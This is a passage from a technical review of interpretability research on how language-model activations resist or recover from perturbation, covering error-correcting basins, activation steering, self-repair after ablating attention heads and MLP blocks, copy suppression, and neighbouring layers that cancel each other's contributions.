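where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of the change along each direction, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the sizes that cross the threshold alone. If $p = 2$, an even mixture crosses the threshold at the same overall size as either direction alone, once we allow for their different sensitivities. A larger $p$ means that the mixture has to be larger.

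In Gemma-2-9B, the median $p$ was 2.30 for directions that separate concepts, such as male from female or rich from poor. It was 2.02 for both random directions and average differences between unrelated activations. Gradually rotating the concept directions towards random ones brought $p$ closer to 2. The difference is consistent but small. If both directions have the same threshold, the mixture has to be $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large, which is about 5% larger for $p = 2.3$, compared with 41% if each feature had a fully independent threshold.

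Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suspect that the true value of $p$ is higher because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy denoising network with known features, $p$ was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. But when they searched for directions with a high $p$, they found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They acknowledge that plateaus may instead reflect a general robustness acquired in training, or a tendency to return to the region of natural activations regardless of what the features are.

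### Natural activations and their basins

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, examined that region directly in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They start from an activation $x$, choose a perpendicular direction $u$ of length 1, and follow the circle

$$\gamma(\theta) = \lVert x\rVert\left(\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}\cos\theta + u\sin\theta\right).$$

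Every point on the circle is as long as $x$, which lies at 0°, with its opposite at 180°. They pass the points through one or more layers and obtain a new closed curve $\eta(\theta)$, on which they measure two things:

- *Norm growth*, $\lVert\eta(\theta)\rVert / \lVert\gamma(\theta)\rVert$, is how much longer the layers make the vector.
- *Expansion rate*, $\lVert d\eta/d\theta\rVert$, is how far the output moves for a small change in angle. Where it is high, the layers spread neighbouring points apart.

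They compare natural activations with three synthetic kinds. *Norm-matched* activations have random directions and realistic lengths. *Shuffled* activations take each entry from a different natural activation. *Gaussian* activations have the same averages and correlations as natural ones.

At most layers, natural activations grew moderately in length and lay in a region of low growth, with much higher growth further round the circle. Shuffled and Gaussian activations lay in a similar region, but many of them shrank. Shrinking is surprising in a residual network. If a layer adds $r$ to $x$, the squared length changes by $2x\cdot r + \lVert r\rVert^2$, so the vector shrinks only if $r$ has a large enough component opposite to $x$. A random $r$ would be nearly perpendicular to $x$ and make it longer.

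Over further layers, the growth rate of the synthetic activations approached that of natural ones, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as a return to natural regions. Matching growth rates alone are weak evidence of this, since two very different vectors can grow at the same rate. The researchers also drew new circles around synthetic activations at successive layers of Llama. A norm-matched activation entered the low-growth region almost immediately, and a shuffled one eventually reached the small peak inside it where natural activations often lie. These results support a return to the general region, but they don't show that the activations regained any particular meaning.

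The expansion rate of a single layer did not distinguish natural from synthetic activations. A difference appeared when the circle was drawn through two activations and followed through several layers. Two natural activations usually had separate low-expansion regions with a high-expansion barrier between them, while two synthetic activations usually shared one low-expansion region.

The table shows how well these measures separate natural from synthetic activations. Each score is the probability that the measure ranks a random natural example above a random synthetic one (for barriers, an example is a pair), so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

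| Model | Norm growth at the best layer, Gaussian | Height of barrier, Gaussian | Height of barrier, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.963 | 0.980 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.965 | 0.938 | 0.986 |

The norm-growth scores vary greatly with depth. In Qwen, the score against Gaussian activations was 0.690 at layer 16 and 0.478 at the last layer. The barrier scores come from a fresh set of 128 natural pairs. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar result earlier, finding no plateaus around activations assembled from sparse autoencoder features.

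### Compression is not yet correction

A low expansion rate shows that layers keep neighbouring states close together, but not that they correct errors. Suppose each layer halved every value. A disturbance that moved 1 to 0.8 would shrink from 0.2 to 0.1, but the distance between the natural values 1 and −1 would also shrink, from 2 to 1. The disturbance would still be a tenth of that distance, so the original value would be no easier to recover in a later layer. In the earlier example, by contrast, the disturbance disappears while 1 and −1 stay apart.

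The barriers are therefore better evidence than the low expansion rates, because they show that layers also keep different natural states apart. The rates are low only relative to the rest of the circle, so a disturbance inside a basin may still grow, but more slowly than elsewhere. Jaca and colleagues found that small random changes kept roughly the same size through the middle layers, which is compatible with basins of this kind. Direct evidence of correction would be a disturbed activation that moves back towards its undisturbed value.

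In some experiments, Finlayson and colleagues also removed all context except the marker that begins a text. They did this to isolate the MLP blocks, which earlier work had identified as the source of plateaus. The norm-growth curves looked similar with the full context restored. But in real text, attention can bring in undisturbed information from other positions, or further changes if those positions are disturbed too, so we can't infer from results without context how much of a disturbance would survive in normal use.

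### Steering from one basin to another

If natural activations lie in separate basins, weak steering should fade and stronger steering should move the activation into a different basin. Finlayson and colleagues looked for this in Llama 3 8B Instruct, along the direction that separates refusals from compliant answers. The two kinds of answer had activations in different basins. When they steered only the first token of the answer to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin, the model refused, and the activations for the following tokens tended to lie in that basin too.

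They measured the effect more systematically by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. The steering vector was the difference between the average activations on Chinese and English Wikipedia at layer 16. Their *adaptive* method varies the vector's strength for each activation so that the steered activation lands at the point of lowest expansion in the next basin. The comparison methods use the vector at its original strength, at a single strength tuned on 1,000 activations, or at the best strength for each activation, found by checking the output. The table gives the share of most likely next tokens that were Chinese or clearly not Chinese; the rest were neutral, such as punctuation.

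| Strength | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: not Chinese | General web text: Chinese | General web text: not Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Tuned | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

On web text, the adaptive method produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens than the tuned strength, a difference of 1.6 percentage points. On Wikipedia, the difference was 0.6 points. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that basins play an active role in the computation. The result does show that the basins' location contains useful information about how far to steer. But the alternatives were either fixed or used the output, so part of the gain may come from adjusting the strength to each activation, which another rule might do equally well.

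*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports that effective steering can be far larger than the typical natural change. The researchers gave Qwen and Llama models examples of a task with the answers shuffled, then tried to restore the right behaviour at the last token. Copying the activation from a correctly ordered prompt at one layer had almost no effect, but copying it at that layer and every later one made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 test prompts. A single steering vector produced 54% of the full effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but it was 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical natural difference.

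When Shih and colleagues subtracted the vector again a few layers later, its effect disappeared. If the activation had settled in a new basin, we would expect the model to have quickly turned the vector into a lasting state, but they found no evidence of this. The test is not decisive, because subtracting such a long vector is itself a very large disturbance and could push a settled activation back out of its basin.

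Small edits can last when they replace one valid value with another. Shih and colleagues trained a model to write down the state of a simple system after each move. They then changed the internal representation of one written state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases for one set of rules and 91% for another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. Nothing marked the edited value as an error for later layers to correct, since the model could have computed that value itself.

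### Edits that fade before the output

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, tried to make a model judge a story as happier by steering at one layer. The probe at that layer registered the change, but its effect on probe readings faded within a few layers and the model's answer did not change. Steering at eight consecutive layers had an effect that lasted to the output. Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to self-repair, but each layer has its own probe, so a change along the direction one probe measures may remain in the residual stream without registering on the next layer's probe.

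In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) tracked a disturbance in LLaDA, a diffusion language model. Such a model starts from a text of placeholder tokens and fills them in over many steps, in any order. It receives no explicit measure of its progress, but probes could estimate the proportion of tokens filled in from the activation at a single position. At layer 6, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the current stage and added the average for a different stage, then compared the probes' estimates with those from an undisturbed run.

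The estimates moved back toward their undisturbed values as the computation went on, and nearly matched them in the final layers. An edit indicating that the model had finished was harder to undo and left a gap even in the deepest layers. The output showed the same pattern. Early edits mostly affected it no more than random edits did, but edits near the end changed the model's confidence in the expected direction.

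This is closer to direct evidence of correction, because it compares each disturbed run with its own undisturbed value. The probes became less accurate in the last layers, which could make a remaining difference look smaller, but this wouldn't explain why early edits had so little effect on the output. The mechanism need not be a basin, because the placeholders are still in the text and later layers can estimate the model's progress again. Rulli and colleagues conclude that the model recomputes this estimate several times. Correction between adjacent layers could also contribute.

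### Recovery in generated text

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied recovery while steering continued. They asked five models to explain everyday subjects and, at every generated token, strengthened a feature unrelated to the question. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain probability while strengthening a feature for body positions. The model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

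Another language model split each response into attempts wherever the response openly started over, and scored each attempt. Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of all responses. For the four smaller models, this figure was below 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses started over. The measure misses any recovery the model doesn't announce, so it can't show how often steering fails for other reasons.

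McKenzie and colleagues looked for a cause inside the model and identified 26 features that respond differently when an answer matches its question than when it answers a different question. Setting these features to zero reduced the rate of restarts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, and left the quality of first attempts almost unchanged. Doing the same to random features that were active as often and as strongly did not reduce recovery. On 20 new questions, setting the 26 features to zero reduced successful recovery by 30–45%. The features therefore contribute to restarts, but most restarts still happen without them.

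Reading off-topic text is enough to make the model restart its response, so it doesn't have to detect the steering itself. Continued steering makes the correction worse. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic response, it started again in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering.

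It is less clear what keeps the model on topic afterwards. In 447 successful recoveries, the text after the correction scored 54.5 for relevance. The steered model's text scored 30.4 when it continued from an equally long passage of relevant text, and 8.7 without such a passage. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent relevant text explains only about half of the improvement. But they chose the 447 cases because the correction had succeeded and did not select the other continuations for success, so part of the remaining difference may come from the selection.

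Getting a model to restart its answer is easier than getting it to correct the answer successfully. Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track whenever its answer went off topic raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%. Training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but its corrections were no more likely to succeed.

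## How later components compensate for a removed one

Ablating a component removes its contribution and alters the residual stream that every later component takes as input. The later components' contributions change as a result, and these changes often compensate for part of what was removed. Researchers call this *self-repair*. Some of the effect comes from other components taking over the lost work, but some of it has simpler causes.

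### Backup name movers

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking their account of the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. They had found three name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, and wanted to know whether they had missed any. They ablated all three at once, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. The model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%.

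They then repeated their path patching in the damaged model and found other heads that now affected the logits directly. They called the eight with the largest effects *backup name movers*. The behaviour of these heads in the normal run varied. Four behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one favoured "John", and the last seemed to copy whichever name was the subject of a clause.

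Gong, Lu and colleagues (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026) repeated the experiment on their own prompts. Ablating the name movers reduced the preference for the right name from 2.57 logits to 2.29, a drop of 11%, and raised the direct contribution of the eight backups from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise preserved the answer, they ablated the name movers again but held the backups at their normal outputs. The preference fell by a further 0.57 logits, about half of the 1.11 the backups had gained, so other components presumably made up some of the difference.

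Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training produced the backups, but researchers next found self-repair in a model trained without dropout.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with prompts about facts. They ablated one attention or MLP block at a time at the last token position, replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. Before and after each ablation, they measured every block's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer.

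*The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations* gives examples in which ablating one attention block made another a little further on contribute much more, while the remaining attention blocks hardly changed. The effect is named after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Many of the later MLP blocks normally lowered the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

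The *compensatory effect* adds up all these changes. If $d_j$ is the direct effect of block $j$ in the normal run and $\tilde d_j$ is its direct effect after the ablation, then

$$\text{compensatory effect} = \sum_{j} \big(\tilde d_j - d_j\big),$$

where $j$ runs over all the attention and MLP blocks that come after the ablated one. Suppose the ablated block had a direct effect of 2.0. A later attention block goes from 0.5 to 1.3, and a later MLP block goes from −1.0 to −0.4. The compensatory effect is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so the later blocks restore 70% of the loss.

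McGrath and colleagues calculated this for every block on 1,209 prompts. For each attention block, they fitted a line that predicts the compensatory effect from the block's direct effect before ablation. The fit was best at layer 23 of 32, where the line explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures how consistent the compensation was, not how complete. If later layers restored exactly a tenth of the loss on every prompt, the line would still explain 100% of the variance. The slope gives the proportion restored, which was about 70% in the middle layers and below 100% everywhere past layer 13.

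The type of compensation also changed with depth. After ablations in early layers, much of the response came from other attention blocks. By layer 23, almost all of it came from MLP blocks that lowered the top answer's logit less than usual. The most predictable compensation was therefore mostly reduced suppression of the top answer, and later blocks did not take over the removed block's function.

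Two toy functions separate these cases. Let a component output $x = u$, where $u$ comes from the input, and let the final output be $y = x + f$, where $f$ is the response of a later component. In the first case the later component erases, with $f = -x$. In the second it acts as a backup, with $f = 0$ when $x = u$ and $f = u$ otherwise. If $u = 2$, ablating the first component gives:

| Later component | $x + f$ in the normal run | $x + f$ with $x$ set to 0 | Total effect | Compensatory effect |
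|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Backup | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 | +2 |

The total and compensatory effects are the same in both rows, so they can't distinguish the two mechanisms. The normal run can, because the eraser is already writing against the first component and the backup is not. The backup also needs its own access to $u$, while an eraser only needs to receive $x$. How often real "backups" are idle in the normal run is disputed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of what looks like a response to the removal is explained by opposition already present in the undamaged model.

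### Self-repair on ordinary text

A single task or a set of factual prompts might be unusual. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore looked at individual attention heads on ordinary text. For each token, they replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}} .$$

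Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token, and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect on it. Self-repair is the total effect minus the direct effect. Unlike the compensatory effect, it includes the effect of the final normalisation. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

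The self-repair value can be negative. If a head normally raises the correct logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by more than the head's direct effect, the later components are working less well without it. Rushing and Nanda treat this as breakage rather than repair.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" measured self-repair for every attention head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens from The Pile, Pythia's training dataset, and also tested other models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. Many heads, especially in later layers, showed self-repair on average. Because a head has little direct effect on most tokens, the paper also looked separately at the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest, and found self-repair there too.

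The repair was incomplete, since ablating these heads still lowered the correct token's logit on average. It was also very noisy. On some tokens there was almost no repair, and on others it exceeded the head's whole direct effect, so the model did better without the head. One head in Pythia-410M had large direct effects on some tokens, but these had no clear relation to the effect of ablating it. Single heads did not behave more regularly than the whole layers that McGrath and colleagues ablated, although the researchers had expected them to.

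Some of this scatter may come from the method. The replacement comes from unrelated text, and McGrath and colleagues found that ablation results varied substantially with the replacement used. Even so, researchers can't correct an ablation result by assuming a standard rate of repair, such as 70%.

### Repair through normalisation

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia models. The attention and MLP blocks in each layer of these models run in parallel on the same input, so no attention or MLP block comes after a last-layer head, and only the final normalisation can compensate for its removal.

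Let $x$ be the final stream, $S$ the number that normalisation divides it by, and $w$ the unembedding vector of the correct token, with the learned constants folded in. The normal logit is $w \cdot x / S$. Ablating the head changes the stream by $\Delta h$ and the divisor to $S'$, so the new logit is

$$\frac{w\cdot(x + \Delta h)}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\frac{w\cdot x}{S} + \frac{w\cdot \Delta h}{S}\right) = \frac{S}{S'}\big(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}\big).$$

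Subtracting the normal logit gives

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}} .$$

Suppose the normal logit is 15, the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, and the head's direct effect falls by 0.5. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21, so the formula for self-repair gives 0.29, even though no later component changed its output. A 2% change in scale has this much effect because it applies to the whole logit, which is much larger than the head's share. With the same logit and ratio, ablating a head whose direct effect was 0.2 would *raise* the correct logit by about 0.1.

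The divisor shrinks because components often write in similar directions. Suppose the stream has length 100 and the head's output has length 10, with a cosine similarity of 0.25 between them. Removing the output reduces the squared length of the stream from 10,000 to

$$10{,}000 - 2(100)(10)(0.25) + 100 = 9{,}600,$$

which gives a length of 98.0 and a ratio of 1.02. If the researcher adds an unrelated output of the same length in its place, perpendicular to what remains, the squared length goes back up to 9,700 and the ratio is 1.015. Zero ablation should therefore cause more of this repair than a replacement taken from other text.

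On the tokens where one last-layer head in Pythia-160M had its highest direct effect, the ratio was above 1 for every token with zero ablation, 98.75% of tokens with mean ablation, and 90.66% when the head's output was replaced with output from other text. For another head, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had been helping. For some heads in GPT-2 small, however, all three types of ablation changed the scale by similar amounts.

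Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, across many layers and models. They present the figure as a rough indication, and it is easy to misread. They limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to keep extreme values from dominating the average, so an average of 30% could mean 30% on every token, or 100% on three tokens in ten and nothing on the rest. They also sometimes describe the figure as a percentage of the repair, although it is a percentage of the direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 1.0 and the total repair is 0.6, a contribution of 0.3 from normalisation is 30% of the direct effect but half of the repair.

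Normalisation also accounts for much less of the repair when researchers measure the difference between two similar logits than when they measure one logit. In the example with a logit of 15, suppose a rival token has a logit of 12 and the head has no direct effect on it. Rescaling raises the rival's logit by 0.24, so the gap between the two tokens falls from 3.00 to 2.55. Rescaling therefore restores only 0.05 of the 0.5 lost by removing the head.

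Changes in normalisation also fail to explain most of the growth in the backup name movers' effects. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors at their normal values, about 80% of that growth remained.

### Anti-erasure neurons

If a component erases part of what an earlier one wrote, ablating the earlier one leaves the later one with less to erase, as with head N in the running example. Rushing and Nanda call this *anti-erasure*. McGrath and colleagues had observed it in whole MLP blocks, and Rushing and Nanda wanted to know which neurons were responsible.

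In one experiment on Pythia-160M, researchers ablated a head just before the last MLP block and examined the 2% of tokens on which that block compensated most. For each token, they identified the neuron whose contribution to the correct token's logit rose most after the ablation. This neuron usually lowered that logit in the normal run and lowered it less after the ablation. The block as a whole usually raised the logit, so its total contribution hid the neuron's negative effect.

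A few neurons could account for a large share of the repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLP blocks have 11,008 neurons each, the most responsive neuron compensated for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The neurons that responded varied with the text. For the Pythia-160M head, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens.

These results show that erasing neurons contribute to self-repair, but not that they account for most of it. Among thousands of changes, the largest rises will be big, and the falls can be big too. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the last block barely changed, while the other 40% made small changes that partly cancelled out. The rises of the top few neurons can therefore add up to more than the whole block's repair. In Llama-7B, only the most responsive neuron was on average an eraser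 in the normal run, so the others must have responded in some other way.

### Copy suppression

Attention heads can also erase. Two heads in GPT-2 small, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the correct name in the Mary-and-John task, which is puzzling for a trained component. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied one of them, head 7 in layer 10, on general web text to find out what it normally does (*Copy Suppression*, 2023).

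Given the text "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components tend to predict "love", a word that has already appeared. The head attends back to that word and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this *copy suppression*. In the Mary-and-John task, the same behaviour lowers the logit of the right answer, because that answer also appeared earlier in the text.

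To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues built a restricted version of it. The restricted head passes on information only from the earlier tokens that the model is already predicting most strongly (the top 5%), and it can use each one only to lower that token's own logit. Relative to removing the head's direct effect, this version preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output, measured by KL divergence. The test is not very selective, though. In the 2024 version of the paper, they report that the same restriction preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads, although none scored as high.

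Copy suppression leads directly to self-repair. When the name movers no longer predict "Mary", the suppressing heads have less to suppress. To calculate each component's share of the repair, McDougall and colleagues compared its contribution in the normal run, $x_c$, with its contribution after the ablation, $y_c$:

$$\text{share of } c = \frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)},$$

where the sum covers all components after the name movers. The two suppressing heads had a combined share of 39%. Shares of this kind can be negative or exceed 100%. If a suppressing head goes from −1.0 to −0.6, a backup from 0.1 to 0.9, and a third head from 0.3 to 0.1, the net repair is 1.0 and the shares are 40%, 80% and −20%. Also, the 39% seems to come from ablating only the two name movers in layer 9, because the third appears in the results as one of the responding heads. Some of what counts as backup there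 is then an ordinary name mover doing more.

Backup heads and suppressing heads respond in opposite ways to the name movers' output. That output makes the suppressing heads attend more to "Mary" and the backup heads attend less. When it is removed, the suppressing heads attend less to "Mary" and suppress it less, while the backup heads attend more to it and copy it.

Nobody has identified which part of the name movers' output keeps the backups inactive. The name movers write the direction that raises the logit for "Mary", but when McDougall and colleagues removed this direction from the changes that reached later heads' queries, most of the backups responded almost as before. The signal must therefore lie mostly in some other part of the output. Even the suppressing heads depended only partly on the "Mary" direction.

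Suppressing heads also compensate for each other. When one head has lowered a token's logit, the next suppresses that token less, so ablating the first makes the second suppress more. Suppose the first head contributes −1.0 to the logit, and ablating it changes the second's contribution from −0.5 to −0.9. The logit rises by 0.6 instead of 1.0, and Rushing and Nanda's formula gives a self-repair of 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4. The negative value indicates compensation here because the ablated head's own effect was negative.

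McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in several families of models, including the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. It was weaker in Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and on the Mary-and-John task those models had no clear division between heads that promote the right name and heads that oppose it. The detailed account from GPT-2 small may therefore not apply to larger models.

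### How much each mechanism contributes

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the mechanisms together. They ablated the heads that find and copy the right name, and split the repair into parts that add up almost exactly to the total:

$$\text{lost direct effect} - \text{drop in preference} = \text{weaker suppression} + \text{other components} + \text{normalisation}.$$

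The "other components" are all the remaining heads and MLP blocks, so this term includes backups and anti-erasure neurons but also any component that works less well after the ablation. In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32, other components for 0.51 and normalisation for 0.14. Normalisation's share is small partly because the output measure is the difference between two names' logits.

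They then compared six Pythia models after ablations that removed about 0.8 logits of direct effect in each. They repeated each ablation twice, once with the main backups held at their normal outputs and once with two copy-suppression heads held as well. The table gives the drop in preference for the right name, in logits. A negative number means the preference rose.

| Parameters | Direct effect lost | Drop, all free to respond | Drop, backups held | Drop, backups and suppressors held |
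|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models recovered slightly more than the whole loss. The 2.8-billion-parameter model recovered 46% of it, and the two largest about 32%. Much of the difference comes from copy suppression. In the normal run, the suppressing heads reduced the preference by about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so lifting the suppression could restore far less in the largest model.

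The larger models still had effective backups. In the largest, the attention heads outside the ablated and suppressing groups added a net of only 0.07 logits, yet holding the main backups fixed increased the damage by 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that helpful and harmful responses partly cancel in larger models. In the three largest models, holding both groups fixed made the drop larger than the lost direct effect, so something else must have added to the damage.

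These results all concern one task, and most of the comparison across sizes comes from Pythia. Gupta and colleagues also found that repair tended to weaken with size in OPT, another family of open models. The 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied restored about 70% in its middle layers, more than twice the rate of the similarly sized Pythia model here, but they ablated whole layers and used prompts about facts. Gupta and colleagues counted only two heads as suppressing in every model. If larger models spread suppression over more heads, some of it would count under other components, but the total repair would be the same.

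Self-repair also occurs when a component is only partly damaged, so it isn't just an artefact of deleting the component's output. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten name-copying heads in the smallest model to 4-bit numbers, a common way to make models cheaper to run. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct effect, but the model's preference for the right name fell by only 0.54 logits. The researchers chose an unusually crude rounding method, so the figures may not apply to ordinary compression.

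### What self-repair does to circuit discovery

Automated searches for circuits often ablate components one at a time and discard those that make little difference. McGrath and colleagues were working towards such a search when they found the Hydra effect, which can lead the search to discard components that matter. Suppose head A adds 1.0 to the preference for the right answer, and head B adds 0.8 if A is missing and nothing otherwise. Removing A lowers the preference by only 0.2, so a search that discards any head whose removal lowers it by less than 0.3 would discard A.

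If the search tests A first, removing it causes a drop of only 0.2, so the search discards it. B is now active, and removing it would cause a drop of 0.8, so the search keeps it. The resulting circuit contains B, which did nothing in the normal run, instead of A, which performed the task. If the search tests B first, it discards B and keeps A.

A circuit can also closely reproduce the model's normal behaviour without backups. Wang and colleagues compared their full circuit with a simpler one that had no backups and no negative name movers. The simpler circuit came within 0.1 logits of the model's normal preference, while the full circuit was 0.46 away. But the simpler circuit has nothing to replace the name movers if they are removed, whereas the whole model behaves almost as before without them.

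They therefore proposed a test of *completeness*. If $F$ is the average preference for the right name, $M$ the model, $C$ the circuit and $K$ any set of heads in the circuit, then

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means "with $K$ removed". The full circuit did well when $K$ was a random set or a whole class of heads, such as the name movers. When they searched for sets that would make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09 logits, 87% of the model's normal preference. Even the circuit with backups was missing something.

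Ablation searches still work to some extent because repair is usually partial. If later components restore 70% of the lost effect, a head with a direct effect of 2.0 still has a total effect of 0.6, which stands out if most heads have effects near zero. Rushing and Nanda argue that this is usually the case, since a few components matter far more than the rest, and a search only has to decide which components to include.

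This reasoning fails when repair is nearly complete or differs greatly between heads. A head with a direct effect of 1.0 and 90% repair has a total effect of 0.1, so it would rank below a head with a direct effect of 0.4 and no repair. Rushing and Nanda suggest reducing the problem by avoiding zero ablation, holding normalisation fixed, or patching individual paths instead of whole components. The first two deal mainly with repair through normalisation, so they would not reveal a backup.

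Finding backups requires removing components together. When Gong and colleagues ablated the three name movers and the eight backups at once, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects. They also searched for unknown backups by looking for heads whose effects grow once a chosen set is removed.

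## Layers that undo the layer before

Later components can counteract earlier ones even when no component has been removed. The negative name movers do so in GPT-2 small, and Janiak and colleagues traced one head whose output other heads erase two layers later. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that something similar is routine. In most of the open models they tested, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer added, which they call the *Transformer Layer Correction Mechanism*.

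### Opposing contributions

Let $c_l = x_{l+1} - x_l$ be everything layer $l$ adds to the stream at one token position. Patrawala and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the contributions of every pair of layers and averaged it over about 100,000 tokens of text. The average would be near zero if layers added unrelated information and positive if they reinforced one another.

The cosine similarity between what neighbouring layers wrote averaged about −0.2, usually falling between −0.3 and −0.15 and reaching as low as −0.4. Layers further apart wrote in roughly perpendicular or similar directions. The pattern appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, mostly in the first two-thirds of the layers, but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout might explain its absence there, since both include it.

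A similarity of −0.2 is far from what chance would give. In a stream 4,096 numbers wide, the similarity between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.016. Real contributions are less varied than random vectors, so Patrawala and colleagues also compared one layer's contribution on one token with the next layer's on a *different* token. The mean similarity was −0.004 and the standard deviation 0.033. This control also rules out the possibility that one layer always adds the same vector and the next always subtracts it, because that would produce negative similarities between different tokens too.

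Training creates the pattern. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 33,000 steps (about 5% of training), had appeared in the middle layers by step 135,500, and then strengthened and spread. Two OLMo 2 models developed it similarly, and in all three models it developed before any fine-tuning.

Normalisation might encourage layers to undo part of the layer before, although the pattern also appears in Gemma 2, which normalises each block's output as well as its input, and in OLMo 2, which normalises the output instead of the input. When a block receives a rescaled copy of the stream, its input doesn't indicate how long the stream is or how large the block's output needs to be. The block might therefore write too much, and the next layer would then remove some of it.

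### Tokens and blocks

Patrawala and colleagues count a correction whenever two neighbouring layers have a similarity below −0.1. In 79,000 tokens of text from Llama 3.1 8B, a line break had 12.4 corrections on average and the word "sustainability" had 7.6. Numbers, dates and punctuation generally had more than ordinary words. The marker that opens every text had none. Tokens later in a text also had more corrections, about one more for every 1,000 tokens of context.

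They suggest that layers correct each other most on tokens whose meaning depends on context. The evidence from dates is weaker than it looks, because "Jul" and "Today" are probably each a single example repeated 100 times. Each occurred exactly 100 times in 100 documents, with an identical count every time, so they probably come from a fixed header that opens each conversation.

MLP blocks do most of the reversing. Their outputs oppose those of the preceding MLP block and the preceding attention block. Attention outputs oppose earlier MLP outputs but tend to agree with other attention outputs.

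### Scaling the previous layer

Two neighbouring layers could write in opposite directions because both respond to the same earlier information, without the second responding to the first. To test this, Patrawala and colleagues changed the input of layer $l+1$ from $x_l + c_l$ to

$$x_l + (1+\alpha)\,c_l .$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ doubles the previous layer's contribution, and $\alpha = -1$ removes it. The experiment then measured the similarity between $c_l$ and what layer $l+1$ added after this change.

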